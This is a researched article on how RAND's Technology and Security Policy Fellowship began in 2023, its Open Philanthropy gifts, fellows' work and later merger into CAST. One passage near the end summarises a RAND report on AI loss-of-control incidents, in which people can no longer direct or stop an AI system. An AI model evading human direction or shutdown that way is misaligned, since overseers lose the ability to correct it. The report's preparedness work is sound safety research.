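# The founding of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship and its Open Philanthropy funding

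## When and how did RAND start the fellowship?

The Technology and Security Policy Fellowship is a paid research programme at RAND, a large US nonprofit that studies public policy. Fellows work on questions about artificial intelligence, biotechnology and national security, mentored by RAND analysts, and can join at any stage from undergraduate study to mid-career. The best-supported starting date is 2023. In April of that year Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, gave RAND money towards launching a training programme in technology policy, and RAND was inviting applications for the fellowship around the middle of the year. The common dating of "around 2022" instead matches when Jason Matheny, under whom the fellowship began, became RAND's president, in July 2022.

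According to the listing *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, the programme aims to develop new policy analysts and implementers at the intersection of technology and security. *RAND Corporation*, a job-board entry from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the programme more specifically as research on the national and international governance of broadly capable AI, with a narrower strand on AI in synthetic biology. The programme is now named after RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), as in the 2026 listing *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*.

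### How RAND pays for its work

RAND began in the years after the Second World War, when the US Air Force funded its research with few conditions. Schneider said in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview for the ChinaTalk podcast, that RAND had nearly 2,000 employees in 2023 and annual revenue of over $350 million.

Much of that revenue comes from government bodies that commission studies on problems they choose. Matheny told Schneider that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results. RAND's analysts can argue with the question, and he estimated that they persuade the sponsor to accept a better one about a third of the time. RAND also manages four research centers for the secretaries of Defense, the Air Force, the Army and Homeland Security. These centers have steadier federal funding, but they too work on priorities that RAND shares with the department concerned.

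Gifts can let RAND choose its own research questions. Matheny said that such unconstrained money made up a smaller share of RAND's budget in 2023 than in its early years, but that the dollar amount was as large, perhaps larger. He credited foundations and some unusually ambitious work for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, then gave the new fellowship as an example of an open-ended position. Fellows who choose most of their own research have no client to bill for it, which helps explain why a donor was involved so early in the programme's history.

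That donor, Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, funds many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

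Open Philanthropy's interest in AI policy comes from a concern that future AI systems might threaten human survival. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that the funder had long concentrated on this danger and was close to effective altruism, a movement that favours a data-driven approach to charity. Critics in the article called the danger speculative, but both supporters and critics attributed the funder's growing presence in Washington largely to a shortage of government staff who understand the technology. Fellowships are one way to fill that gap. Open Philanthropy, writing about one of its own programmes, called them a proven way for people interested in its priority areas to gain experience of US policy work and find out whether it suits them.

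### Matheny's route to RAND

Matheny, an economist, had already directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops advanced technology for the US intelligence agencies, and had then become founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, by Politico's count, and supplied almost all of its funding. From March 2021 to June 2022 Matheny held senior posts in the Biden White House, where he led policy on technology and national security.

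RAND announced Matheny's appointment on June 7, 2022. He became its sixth president on July 5, succeeding Michael Rich, who had led the organisation since 2011, according to the press release in citybiz (2022). Michael Leiter, who chaired RAND's trustees, praised Matheny's "vision for supporting future generations of policy researchers and leaders", among other qualities. That description would fit either a fellowship for new analysts or RAND's existing graduate school, and the release has no mention of a fellowship.

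Matheny came to RAND with a working relationship with Open Philanthropy. Schneider remarked in the interview that the donor had given Matheny a lot of latitude in CSET's early years. Nine months after he took office at RAND, Open Philanthropy gave RAND money and also let him decide how to spend it.

### The April 2023 gift

Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists the gift as $5.5 million, awarded in April 2023. Open Philanthropy explained in its own notice that Matheny could spend the money at his discretion, and that he had designated it to launch "a technology policy training program" and a research fund meant to give policymakers the information they need for decisions about emerging technology and security.

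Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the gift. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work on technology and security at IARPA, CSET and the White House, and believed RAND was well placed to use the money to great effect. It classed the gift as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Its notice of the gift doesn't include a number of fellows, a syllabus or a measure of success.

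Because the gift was discretionary, the training programme was formally Matheny's choice and not a service that Open Philanthropy had ordered. It is less clear how much the two sides had discussed it beforehand. Open Philanthropy probably knew something of Matheny's plans, since it put "Fellowships" in the grant's title, unless it chose the title after he had made his decision.

Open Philanthropy did not publish how much of the $5.5 million went to the training programme and how much to the research fund, so the full sum cannot be treated as the fellowship's starting budget. Politico described the April money as a grant for research into potential risks from advanced AI and did not mention the training programme.

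### Was the "training program" the fellowship?

Open Philanthropy referred to a "technology policy training program" in its notice but did not name the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. That the two are the same is a fairly strong inference.

The training program in the notice appears to be the fellowship, since the grant's title uses the word "Fellowships" where the notice mentions a training program. The timing also fits, because Open Philanthropy wrote of launching something new in connection with an April 2023 gift, and within months Matheny was advertising a new fellowship on technology and security policy. The fellowship also trains people by pairing them with experienced analysts.

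It is also hard to find another candidate. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the training program and RAND's graduate school separately among the uses of a further gift that Open Philanthropy made in October 2023. The school, then called the Pardee RAND Graduate School, is the most obvious alternative because it also trains policy analysts. RAND's other programs look even less likely. Its *Site Map* listed eight educational programs in 2026, including fellowships in nuclear security and others linked to the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security. Judging by their names, only the CAST fellowship is about technology policy.

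Some of the training money may have reached doctoral students at RAND's graduate school, which has used a title very close to the fellowship's. RAND's staff page *Aris Richardson* lists a doctoral student there as a "Technology and Security Policy Scholar." However, support for doctoral students would fit more naturally under the graduate school's own item in the October gift, and the April title does not use the word "scholar." This possibility weakens the inference a little but is not a better reading.

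### Testing the 2022 date

If the fellowship began in 2022, RAND started it within six months of Matheny's arrival and before receiving the gift that apparently paid for its launch. Web searches turn up no RAND notice or fellow's biography from 2022 that mentions the programme. This is weak evidence by itself, because a small trial with one or two people might have left no trace online. But it leaves the date of Matheny's appointment as the only evidence for 2022.

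The evidence for 2023 varies in quality. ERA Fellowship's *2023 Mentors*, a list from a separate research programme, includes Christopher Byrd, a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND who specialised in AI governance, US–China relations and defence policy. The heading doesn't prove that he was a fellow that year, because the biographies under it were written at different times. In one, a mentor has recently won a place on a course for fall 2018. If text that old stayed on the list, newer text could have been added after 2023. Byrd's entry also doesn't give a month. RAND's own web page *Jeffrey Lee* describes a biosecurity researcher as a former Technology and Security Policy Fellow, again without dates.

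Matheny's own words are better evidence. Schneider published the interview during RAND's 75th anniversary year, shortly after Matheny's first anniversary as president, so in July 2023 or later. Matheny said that RAND had "just recently put out a call for applications" for the fellowship and that the call was still open. He later said "the introduction of fellowships to RAND" was helping with hiring in fields such as AI and synthetic biology. RAND had done little hiring during the pandemic and was now recruiting mostly at junior and middle levels. He was describing a new scheme meant to fill a staffing gap. A few fellows, possibly including Byrd, may have been appointed earlier, but his account is difficult to reconcile with a programme that had been running since the previous year.

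Open Philanthropy's similarly named Technology Policy Fellowship, which placed people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, may have added to the confusion. According to an old page for it, now on Coefficient Giving's site, the 2022 application deadline had passed and placements were due to begin in early or mid-2023. That programme became the Horizon fellowship, and Politico found Horizon fellows at RAND and CSET. Someone could therefore have applied in 2022, joined RAND as a technology fellow and drawn a salary funded by Open Philanthropy without holding RAND's own fellowship.

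RAND changed leadership in 2022, and the documented launch of the fellowship followed in 2023. RAND received the gift that April and issued an open call for applications around the middle of the year. The exact dates when RAND first advertised the posts and when the first fellow started work are unknown.

### The Technology and Security Policy Center

RAND housed the fellowship in its Technology and Security Policy Center, or TASP. The center studied how "dual-use" technologies such as AI and biotechnology, which can be used for good or harm, change the competition between countries and the threats they face. RAND counts TASP and the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats and emerging technologies, among the first centers of its Global and Emerging Risks division.

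Jeff Alstott, TASP's founding director, had a career similar to Matheny's. He managed a research portfolio at IARPA that included AI, biosecurity and forecasting, according to *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. He then held technology posts at the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he worked alongside Matheny, Politico reported. He was at RAND by April 2023, the month of the gift, and that month he was sending a proposal for AI licensing to people outside RAND.

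TASP's opening date is less clear than the fellowship's. When Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, the witness list in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) identified him as a senior information scientist and did not mention a center. A year later, a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cited the same testimony and called him director of the Center for Technology and Security Policy, another form of TASP's name. The committee may have taken that title from his written testimony or used the post he held by 2024, so neither document shows whether the center existed at the time of the hearing.

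A later job notice narrows the range. According to RAND's announcement, TASP and the Meselson Center merged to form CAST on October 1, 2025. *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, a RAND vacancy posted on the jobs site Teal, states that the merged center reached about 75 full-time staff "in less than three years" from the start of its two predecessors. RAND must have written the notice around the time of the merger or later, so TASP cannot have begun much before October 2022. If RAND wrote it in 2026, the copyright year on Teal's page, TASP cannot have begun before 2023. Either way, TASP did not yet exist when Matheny took office. It may have opened at about the same time as the fellowship, or RAND may have begun recruiting fellows before setting up the center that would house them.

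## How much did Open Philanthropy give, and what was the money for?

The April 2023 gift was the first of several. By May 2025 Open Philanthropy had given RAND $26 million in five gifts that went at least partly to the fellowship. It gave another $6 million to TASP, the centre that housed the fellowship, for a total of $32 million. All five gifts also paid for other things, and neither organisation has published a breakdown, so these totals don't show the fellowship's budget.

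| Date | Amount | Stated uses | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Launch of the training programme; launch of a research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; Pardee RAND Graduate School; new China research center; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
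| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives, probably the same four as in October 2023 | Not confirmed |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four as in October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser |

The October 2023 gift was the largest in the series and the first to fund anything beyond the original two projects. Open Philanthropy listed four uses for it after the word "including", so there may have been others. The April 2024 gift went only to the original two projects, the training programme and the research fund. The date of that gift comes from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*.

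The July 2024 gift belongs in the group because Open Philanthropy titled it "Emerging Technology Initiatives", the same title it gave the October 2023 and May 2025 gifts, which have identical lists of uses. The TASP gift followed a month later. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, Trevor Levin, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, recommended it.

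The last gift on public record appears to date from May 2025. No award to RAND is known under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving. RAND lists Coefficient Giving among its supporters for fiscal year 2025, but that year ended in September 2025, before the name change, so the listing is not evidence of a later gift.

### Why the totals are not a budget

The fellowship must have received less than the full $26 million, because Open Philanthropy also named the research fund, the graduate school and the China center as recipients. Its exact share is unknown, and could have been most of each gift or a small part of it.

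RAND could also have spent more than $26 million on fellows. TASP may have used some of its own $6 million for them, and RAND could have added money from other donors or from its general funds. The $32 million total could overstate spending on fellows, since a research center also has to pay its permanent staff and run its projects.

The lists of uses are a rough guide at best. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* repeats the October 2023 list word for word and still describes the China center as "new" 19 months later, so someone probably copied the old text. The list shows which programmes were eligible for the money, but it is poor evidence that each got a meaningful part of the 2025 gift.

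The gifts also can't be turned into a yearly budget, because the notices don't include a period over which RAND was to spend the money. Counting only the five gifts that supported the training programme, Open Philanthropy gave $16 million in 2023, $7.5 million in 2024 and $2.5 million in 2025. A large gift in late 2023 may have been meant to last for several years, so the decline in giving doesn't necessarily mean that the programme's budget shrank.

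### How a discretionary gift works

For Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, a member of its staff recommended a sum, a funder such as Good Ventures paid it, and Matheny decided which programmes inside RAND would receive it. Open Philanthropy then published a short notice with the amount and his choices. These gifts differed from ordinary restricted grants, which the recipient has to spend on a purpose agreed with the donor.

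In those notices, Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny "has designated" or "has allocated" the funding, so it knew where the money was going by the time it wrote them. For TASP, it also put the center's name in the title of the gift. The notices don't show whether Matheny could have made a very different choice and still expected another gift the next year.

RAND has a reason to want money on these terms. On its *How We're Funded* page, updated in October 2026, RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. The fellowship's largely self-chosen research fits that description.

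Outsiders can trace the money to RAND but not to its uses within RAND. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a funding profile compiled from tax filings, lists nine payments from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024, all for "general support". RAND's own list of supporters puts the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages giving accounts for other donors, under "unrestricted gifts" and notes that Coefficient Giving recommended the money. RAND names every donor of at least $100,000 but doesn't publish how much each one gave.

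These records omit most of what a reader would need to judge the fellowship as an investment, including what the programme cost in any year and what share of that Open Philanthropy paid. If Matheny later moved money between the fellowship and the research fund, public documents would not necessarily reveal it. Money for commissioned research is easier to follow because the client's contract ties it to a particular piece of work.

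None of this is improper. Unrestricted gifts are normal for nonprofits, and many charities prefer them. Open Philanthropy also disclosed more than it had to by publishing notices that mention the training programme, which the tax filings do not.

### How large were the sums?

The money was modest for RAND as a whole. RAND's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for October 2022 to September 2023 reports total revenue of $467.2 million, well above the "over $350 million" that Schneider mentioned. The two 2023 gifts that supported the training programme totalled $16 million, equal to about 3.4% of that revenue. This percentage only shows relative size, because the October gift arrived just after the fiscal year closed. The April gift alone was about 1.2% of the year's revenue.

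Total revenue may be the wrong comparison, though, because nearly 70% of it ($321.8 million) came from government grants, which RAND could not simply redirect to a new fellowship. RAND also reported $116.4 million in contributions, gifts and grants from non-government sources, and $16 million is about 14% of that. Even that share probably understates how much the gifts mattered, because the $116.4 million includes grants for specific projects. Open Philanthropy's share of the funds that Matheny could assign as he liked must have been larger, perhaps much larger, but RAND does not publish the total of those funds.

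By the 2025 fiscal year, the known gifts were smaller relative to RAND's fundraising. RAND took in $59.2 million in contributions that year, out of revenue of $469.7 million, and listed a separate $32.2 million from foundations. The May 2025 gift equals about 4% of the contributions. RAND calculates these figures net of subcontracts, so they are not strictly comparable with those in its tax return.

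RAND later advertised fellowship stipends of about $40,000 to $200,000 a year, depending on experience. If the whole $5.5 million gift of April 2023 had gone to stipends, it would have paid for about 137 years of a fellow's time at the lower rate or 27 at the higher one. These are upper bounds because they leave nothing for the research fund, which was half of the gift's stated purpose, or for overhead such as offices, benefits and the time of the analysts who mentor fellows. They also rely on stipends advertised after the gift was made.

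As a rough correction, suppose that the training programme received half of the $5.5 million gift and that each dollar of stipend brought another dollar of costs, since RAND's total spending in the 2023 fiscal year was about twice its wage bill. The gift would then have paid for about 34 fellow-years at the lowest stipend and about 7 at the highest. Both assumptions are guesses, and a fellow probably costs less to support than the average RAND employee. Still, the first gift was enough to start a programme with a fair number of people, though probably not enough to run a large one for long.

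### The biosecurity gift

In 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave RAND money for work on biological threats. Politico reported the gift as $10 million in its October 2023 article, but Open Philanthropy gave the figure as $14 million in its own notice. According to the notice, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, recommended the gift.

The tax filings partly explain the difference. Grantable lists three large payments from Good Ventures to RAND for 2023, of $10.5 million, $10 million and $5.5 million. The first and last match the two gifts for emerging technology. The $10 million payment matches Politico's figure and no other known gift, so it is almost certainly the biosecurity money. Politico seems to have been right about what RAND had received, or at least about the first award.

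The other $4 million is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy may have enlarged the gift after Politico's article, or it may have planned from the start to pay in instalments. Good Ventures made no payment of exactly $4 million in 2024, but it made payments of $2.5 million and $2 million that do not match any single announced gift, and either could include part of the balance. A different donor may instead have paid the rest. Coefficient Giving (2025) describes itself as a funder and adviser that works with many donors, and the entry for the National Philanthropic Trust in RAND's list shows that some of the money it recommended did reach RAND by another route. Most likely, the full gift was $14 million, of which Good Ventures paid $10 million in 2023.

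This $14 million gift was also at Matheny's discretion. He designated it for research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and for building "the talent pipeline for biosecurity", which means training and recruiting people. Some of the money may have paid for fellows, since the fellowship also covers biotechnology. But Open Philanthropy did not mention the technology policy training programme in this notice, and RAND could have built up its biosecurity staff in other ways, so the gift does not belong in the $26 million or the $32 million.

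A smaller gift had even less to do with the fellowship. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $3.4 million over two years, which Matheny put towards a forecasting platform for professional forecasters and RAND staff, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*. Benjamin Tereick of the forecasting team recommended the gift. Including this and the biosecurity gift, Open Philanthropy's known gifts to RAND between 2023 and May 2025 total $49.4 million.

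Good Ventures itself paid $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, while the gifts announced by the end of 2024 total $46.9 million. Payment in instalments and money from other donors could easily account for the gap. Payments and announced gifts are different measures, so figures from the two kinds of record can't simply be added together.

### Other donors

Open Philanthropy was the largest known donor to this part of RAND's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also supported TASP directly in its 2025 round. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records $1 million from Tallinn plus $22,000 linked to a matching pledge. RAND lists Tallinn among the donors of "directed gifts" in its 2025 fiscal year. That fits a gift to a named center, but the list doesn't match donors to programmes, and the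 entry could refer to an earlier donation.

Tallinn's gift and Open Philanthropy's $6 million both went to TASP and differed mainly in how they were given. If the entry does refer to this gift, Tallinn gave his money for the center, whereas Open Philanthropy gave its money to Matheny, who chose the center. Tallinn's money was general support, so it could have paid for fellows, permanent researchers or anything else the center needed.

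RAND also received money from other funders with an interest in effective altruism or in risks from AI. It lists Longview, which advises wealthy donors, among the sources of its unrestricted gifts, and Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that sends donations to charities it considers effective, among the sources of its directed ones. Grantable lists 2024 grants to RAND of $1 million from Founders Pledge and $250,000 from the Waking Up Foundation. Their descriptions are so general that the grants could have supported almost any research at RAND, and there is no evidence that either paid for the fellowship.

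A much larger sum went to a related project. The Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund ambitious charitable work, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by RAND and the nonprofit METR to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The remaining $21 million or so was presumably for RAND, which would make RAND's share larger than any single gift from Open Philanthropy. RAND's *Canary* describes research on evaluating AI and on biosecurity, not a training scheme.

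Good Ventures may also have contributed to Canary. It paid RAND $666,667, a third of $2 million, in each of 2023 and 2024, and neither payment matches an announced gift. The High Tide Foundation gave RAND $333,334 for Canary in 2024, a third of $1 million. All three payments could be instalments of three-year pledges to Canary, though this is a guess based only on the amounts.

Grantable ranks Good Ventures as RAND's largest grantmaker, with $39.3 million (79%) of the $50 million it counts between 2020 and 2024. Good Ventures was clearly a major donor, but 79% is not its share of RAND's philanthropic income. RAND reported more than twice Grantable's total in non-government money in the 2023 fiscal year alone, and Grantable's list of RAND's 25 largest funders omits the Gates Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, both of which RAND thanks for support in 2025.

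## What were fellows hired to do, and how has the programme changed?

RAND hired fellows to research technology and security questions, mostly of their own choosing, and to spend up to about a day a week on analysis for policymakers. The usual first term later fell from a year to six months. RAND began advertising salaried posts that look much like the fellowship. In October 2025, it merged the center that ran the programme into CAST. It is unclear whether RAND was still accepting new fellows in late 2026.

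An early version of the listing *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* gave the programme's aim as developing "policy analysts and implementors". Implementers carry out policy, usually from inside government, so RAND presumably expected some fellows to leave for jobs elsewhere.

### How fellows divided their time

In 2023 Matheny told Schneider that fellows could decide how to spend about 80% of their time. The other 20% was for policy analysis on real projects, which might put a fellow in contact with an assistant secretary of defense or state. He said very few research posts offered anything similar.

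RAND's permanent researchers have some of this freedom too. Matheny said most of them pick their projects and form their own teams. But they compete for places on those teams and often work on commissioned studies, which fellows could mostly avoid.

The early listing put client work at "up to an average of one day per week", the same fifth of a full-time week. But it described this work as an opportunity, while Matheny spoke as if all fellows did it. For a fellow working half time, one day a week would have been 40% of the job.

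Fellows may have had less choice of subject later on, though the range was still wide. In the early listing they did independent research on "an area of technology and security policy", which could include subjects as different as missile defence and undersea cables. Later listings refer to the research areas of TASP and then of CAST. According to RAND, CAST's areas include AI's energy needs, the computing power behind advanced AI, the security of AI systems and the risks where AI and biology overlap. It also studies "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image biomolecules that could endanger people, animals and plants.

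### The Stanton fellowship

RAND already had a programme with a similar division of time. Since 2010, RAND has hosted Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows with support from a foundation created by Frank Stanton, a former president of CBS who also chaired RAND's trustees. According to RAND, these fellows spend a year on independent research and can join client-sponsored studies for up to one day a week.

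The descriptions of the technology fellowship and the Stanton fellowship both offer fellows the opportunity "to be associated with RAND client-sponsored research", so one description may have borrowed from the other. However, no source shows that RAND modelled the technology fellowship on the Stanton one. Matheny spoke in 2023 as if fellowships were new to RAND, which suggests that he was not thinking of the older programme.

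The rule on client work for Stanton fellows has also varied. According to Drexel University's undated notice *Stanton Fellowship*, fellows are expected to spend about a quarter of their time on client research. If that was the older rule, RAND may have adopted the one-day limit for Stanton fellows only after using it in the technology fellowship.

The Stanton and technology fellowships recruit very different people. Stanton fellows are mainly postdoctoral researchers and junior faculty, and a doctoral student needs at least three approved dissertation chapters to apply. They start in September and work from one of three RAND offices. RAND offers up to two places a year, although it has sometimes hosted three, and pays $75,000, $110,000 or $137,000 depending on career stage. The technology fellowship takes undergraduates, allows remote work and has a much wider pay range.

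### Terms and pay

The Effective Altruism website has carried three versions of the technology fellowship's terms. The first, undated, does not mention TASP. The second names TASP, and the third, from 2026, names CAST.

| | Early listing | TASP listing | CAST listing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual first term | One year | Six months | Six months |
| Maximum | Three years | Three years | Three years |
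| Client research | Up to a day a week on average | Up to a day a week | Not mentioned |
| Place of work | Remote or any RAND location | Remote or in an office, US or UK | Remote or in a US or UK office, with San Francisco or Washington preferred |
| US stipend | Not mentioned | $40,000–$200,000 | $40,000–$200,000 |

All three versions allow part-time work and are open to the same range of career stages. In the two later versions, US fellows get help with health and dental insurance, and UK pay depends on experience.

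The website used AI to write the two later versions and asks readers to report inconsistencies, so small differences between them could come from the software rather than RAND. For example, *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* doesn't mention client research, but this is weak evidence that RAND dropped it. Web searches turn up no RAND page with the full terms.

The main figures are probably right. *Students Can Earn Up to $40,000 Through Prestigious Policy Fellowship*, an undated newsletter by That Black Chemist about opportunities for students, gives the same stipend range and a length of six months to three years. The newsletter isn't very carefully written, since its headline presents the bottom of the range as the maximum. But it appears to be a separate summary of RAND's terms, and it describes the programme as part of TASP.

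Because the newsletter and the listing both refer to TASP, RAND must have introduced the shorter first term before the merger in October 2025, unless both used an out-of-date name. RAND has given no public reason for the change. A six-month term would suit students and let RAND try out more people, but it is a riskier offer for someone leaving a permanent job. Fellows could still stay for three years if RAND kept renewing their terms.

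Applicants also had to be able to obtain and keep a government security clearance. The later version of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* limits eligibility to US or UK citizens and people who have lived in the UK for at least 12 months. Fellows also needed the right to work in the country where they would be based. These rules excluded most foreign nationals, however well qualified, although the programme accepted people with little experience. The clearance requirement does not show how many fellows held a clearance or did classified work.

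### What individual fellows worked on

RAND recruited fellows across the range of experience it advertised. Ashley Lin was a fellow while finishing a bachelor's degree at Georgetown University and working towards a master's there, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin*. Her subjects included semiconductors, energy and relations between the United States, China and Taiwan. Matt Chessen came to RAND after a career as a US diplomat, during which he led the State Department's AI strategy. Lawfare's *Matt Chessen* describes him as a fellow leading work on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks.

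Some fellows combined the post with other commitments. In 2025, CNAS listed Christian Chung as a RAND fellow, a doctoral student at Princeton and an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve. He had already spent more than a decade in the US intelligence community.

Christopher Byrd, one of the earliest known fellows, studied export controls on AI and the security of the data centers that run the most advanced systems. According to ERA Fellowship, his interests included "on-chip mechanisms", which are controls built into the hardware. He had done AI policy research at the Defense Innovation Board and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and had consulted for AI companies and government clients. What he did after the fellowship is unclear.

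Gabriel Kulp worked on some of the same problems from the engineering side. According to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, he was starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing infrastructure for AI. He had also studied how hardware could help enforce export controls and how countries could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Building prototypes is unusual work for a policy fellowship, which suggests that fellows had some freedom to choose their methods as well as their subjects.

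Jeffrey Lee moved from the fellowship to a research post at CAST. Lee trained as a molecular biologist and wrote a doctoral dissertation at Princeton on gut bacteria. At CAST, Lee now designs tests of whether highly capable AI models could help someone misuse biology, according to RAND. Gaurav Sett, a computer scientist and former fellow, is now a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school, according to IFP, a think tank where Sett is also a non-resident fellow.

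These cases don't show what usually happened to fellows. People who remain in policy research tend to have public biographies, and RAND's own site features those who stayed. A fellow who took a classified government job might leave no trace online.

Fellows also contributed to RAND's published research. Longterm Wiki lists Marianne Lu as a co-author, with Elika Somani, Anjay Friedman and Henry Wu, of the 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The report treats loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, as a problem for emergency planners. Its main conclusion is that preparation and response need to be stronger. Lawfare's *Marianne Lu* identifies her as a TASP fellow but gives no dates, so she may have done some of the work before or after her fellowship.

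### New staff posts in 2025

In 2025 TASP was also recruiting fixed-term staff. RAND's *AI Policy Research Associate* listing advertised a junior post at $47,000 to $156,000 a year. That summer, the *Technical AI Policy Associate* listing on ClearanceJobs was for someone who could quickly learn about AI chips, data centers and export controls.

The "resident" posts that RAND advertised in July 2025 were the most similar to the fellowship. Residents started on a one-year term, renewable for up to three years in total, as fellows once had. RAND wrote that it chose a one-year term "to create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change". Residents could work part-time or possibly remotely.

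Residents had less freedom than Matheny had promised fellows. They joined one or more of the center's teams, and RAND offered only "some ability" to match projects to their interests. Some of the work was rapid analysis for officials, such as TASP's response to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan.

Residents also needed more experience. The minimum was a doctorate, a master's degree with three years of relevant work, or a bachelor's degree with five. They earned $115,400 to $246,600, so the lowest salary was almost three times the minimum fellowship stipend. However, residents were preferred, but not required, to be able to get a US security clearance, so a foreign researcher who couldn't become a fellow might have been able to join the same center as a resident.

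RAND continued to advertise these posts after the merger. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026), posted that April, offered $110,900 to $183,300. The lower maximum may only mean that RAND was hiring for fewer grades. The CAST fellowship listing also dates from 2026, so there is no evidence that residents replaced fellows. But the center no longer had to rely on fellowships to bring people in for a year or two.

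### Where TASP's alumni went

In the July 2025 advertisement, RAND wrote that TASP alumni had taken important roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. Others had gone to the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes or the European Union's AI Office. RAND also listed alumni at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, at other think tanks and at new technology ventures.

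This fits the fellowship's aim of training people to carry out policy as well as study it. But RAND was trying to attract applicants, and it was describing alumni of the whole center, who would include former staff as well as former fellows. It gave no names, numbers or job titles, so the list would be accurate even if it reflected only one person at each institution.

### The merger into CAST

RAND presented TASP's October 1, 2025 merger with the Meselson Center as a way to combine policy analysis with technical expertise. The fellowship had covered biotechnology from early on, so the merger brought its two main subjects into one center. Lee's job of testing AI models for biological risks, for example, involves both.

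Sella Nevo, CAST's founding director, had previously worked on using AI to save and improve lives. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) lists shaping policies that protect global security among the center's purposes. The fellowship's early aim was to develop people, but it could also serve CAST's research and policy goals.

In July 2025 TASP had a team working on the geopolitics of AGI, but RAND now lists a separate Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, led by Joel Predd, alongside CAST. Chessen worked on this subject as a fellow, so a fellow with the same interests might now fit better outside CAST.

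CAST grew to about 75 full-time staff in under three years, which was fast for a research group. RAND sought an associate director of operations on Teal to direct 10 operations and administrative staff. If the 75 includes those 10, about 65 people did other work.

The figure of 75 is not a count of fellows and probably excludes most or all of them, because they receive stipends and many may work part-time. RAND's *Staff* page for the center names eight leaders and no fellows. RAND lists all 32 Stanton fellows by year, from 2010 to the 2026–27 intake, but it has published no similar list or total for the technology fellowship. The number of technology fellows could therefore have grown with the center or shrunk as RAND hired more staff.

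### Is the fellowship still open?

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. When TASP ran the programme, That Black Chemist described applications as open year-round. The CAST listing shows that someone was still promoting the programme in 2026, and RAND's site map still included a "Center on AI, Security, and Technology Fellowship" that August.

RAND's more prominent pages did not mention the fellowship that autumn. In October, CAST's page directed people who wanted to get involved to staff jobs and mentioned the center's work with students at RAND's graduate school. In late November, RAND's *Educational Opportunities* page covered summer associates, the graduate school, Stanton fellows and fellowships for the military and the Department of Homeland Security.

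Those omissions don't prove that RAND closed the programme. The educational page also leaves out the Faculty Leaders Program, which appears in the site map, so the page may list only some of RAND's programmes. A site map can keep an entry after a programme stops recruiting, though. RAND was probably not promoting the fellowship widely by November 2026, but it had made no known announcement of the fellowship's end. Anyone hoping to apply would need to ask CAST.

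## Did Open Philanthropy's money influence RAND's AI policy work?

Open Philanthropy's money very probably affected which questions about AI RAND studied and who worked on them. There is no public evidence that the donor told RAND what to conclude.

The public argument began in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It cited more than $15 million in gifts to RAND that year, ties between the people involved and the AI company Anthropic, and a plan for AI licensing that a RAND researcher had circulated privately. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that the money did not affect RAND's recommendations about long-term AI dangers and that RAND had "strict guidelines" to stop funders from influencing its analysis or results.

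### The ties to Anthropic

In September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to balance its investors' interests against the public's. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company but can elect some of its directors, and would eventually elect a majority. Matheny therefore helped oversee an AI company while running RAND, which advised the government on AI rules.

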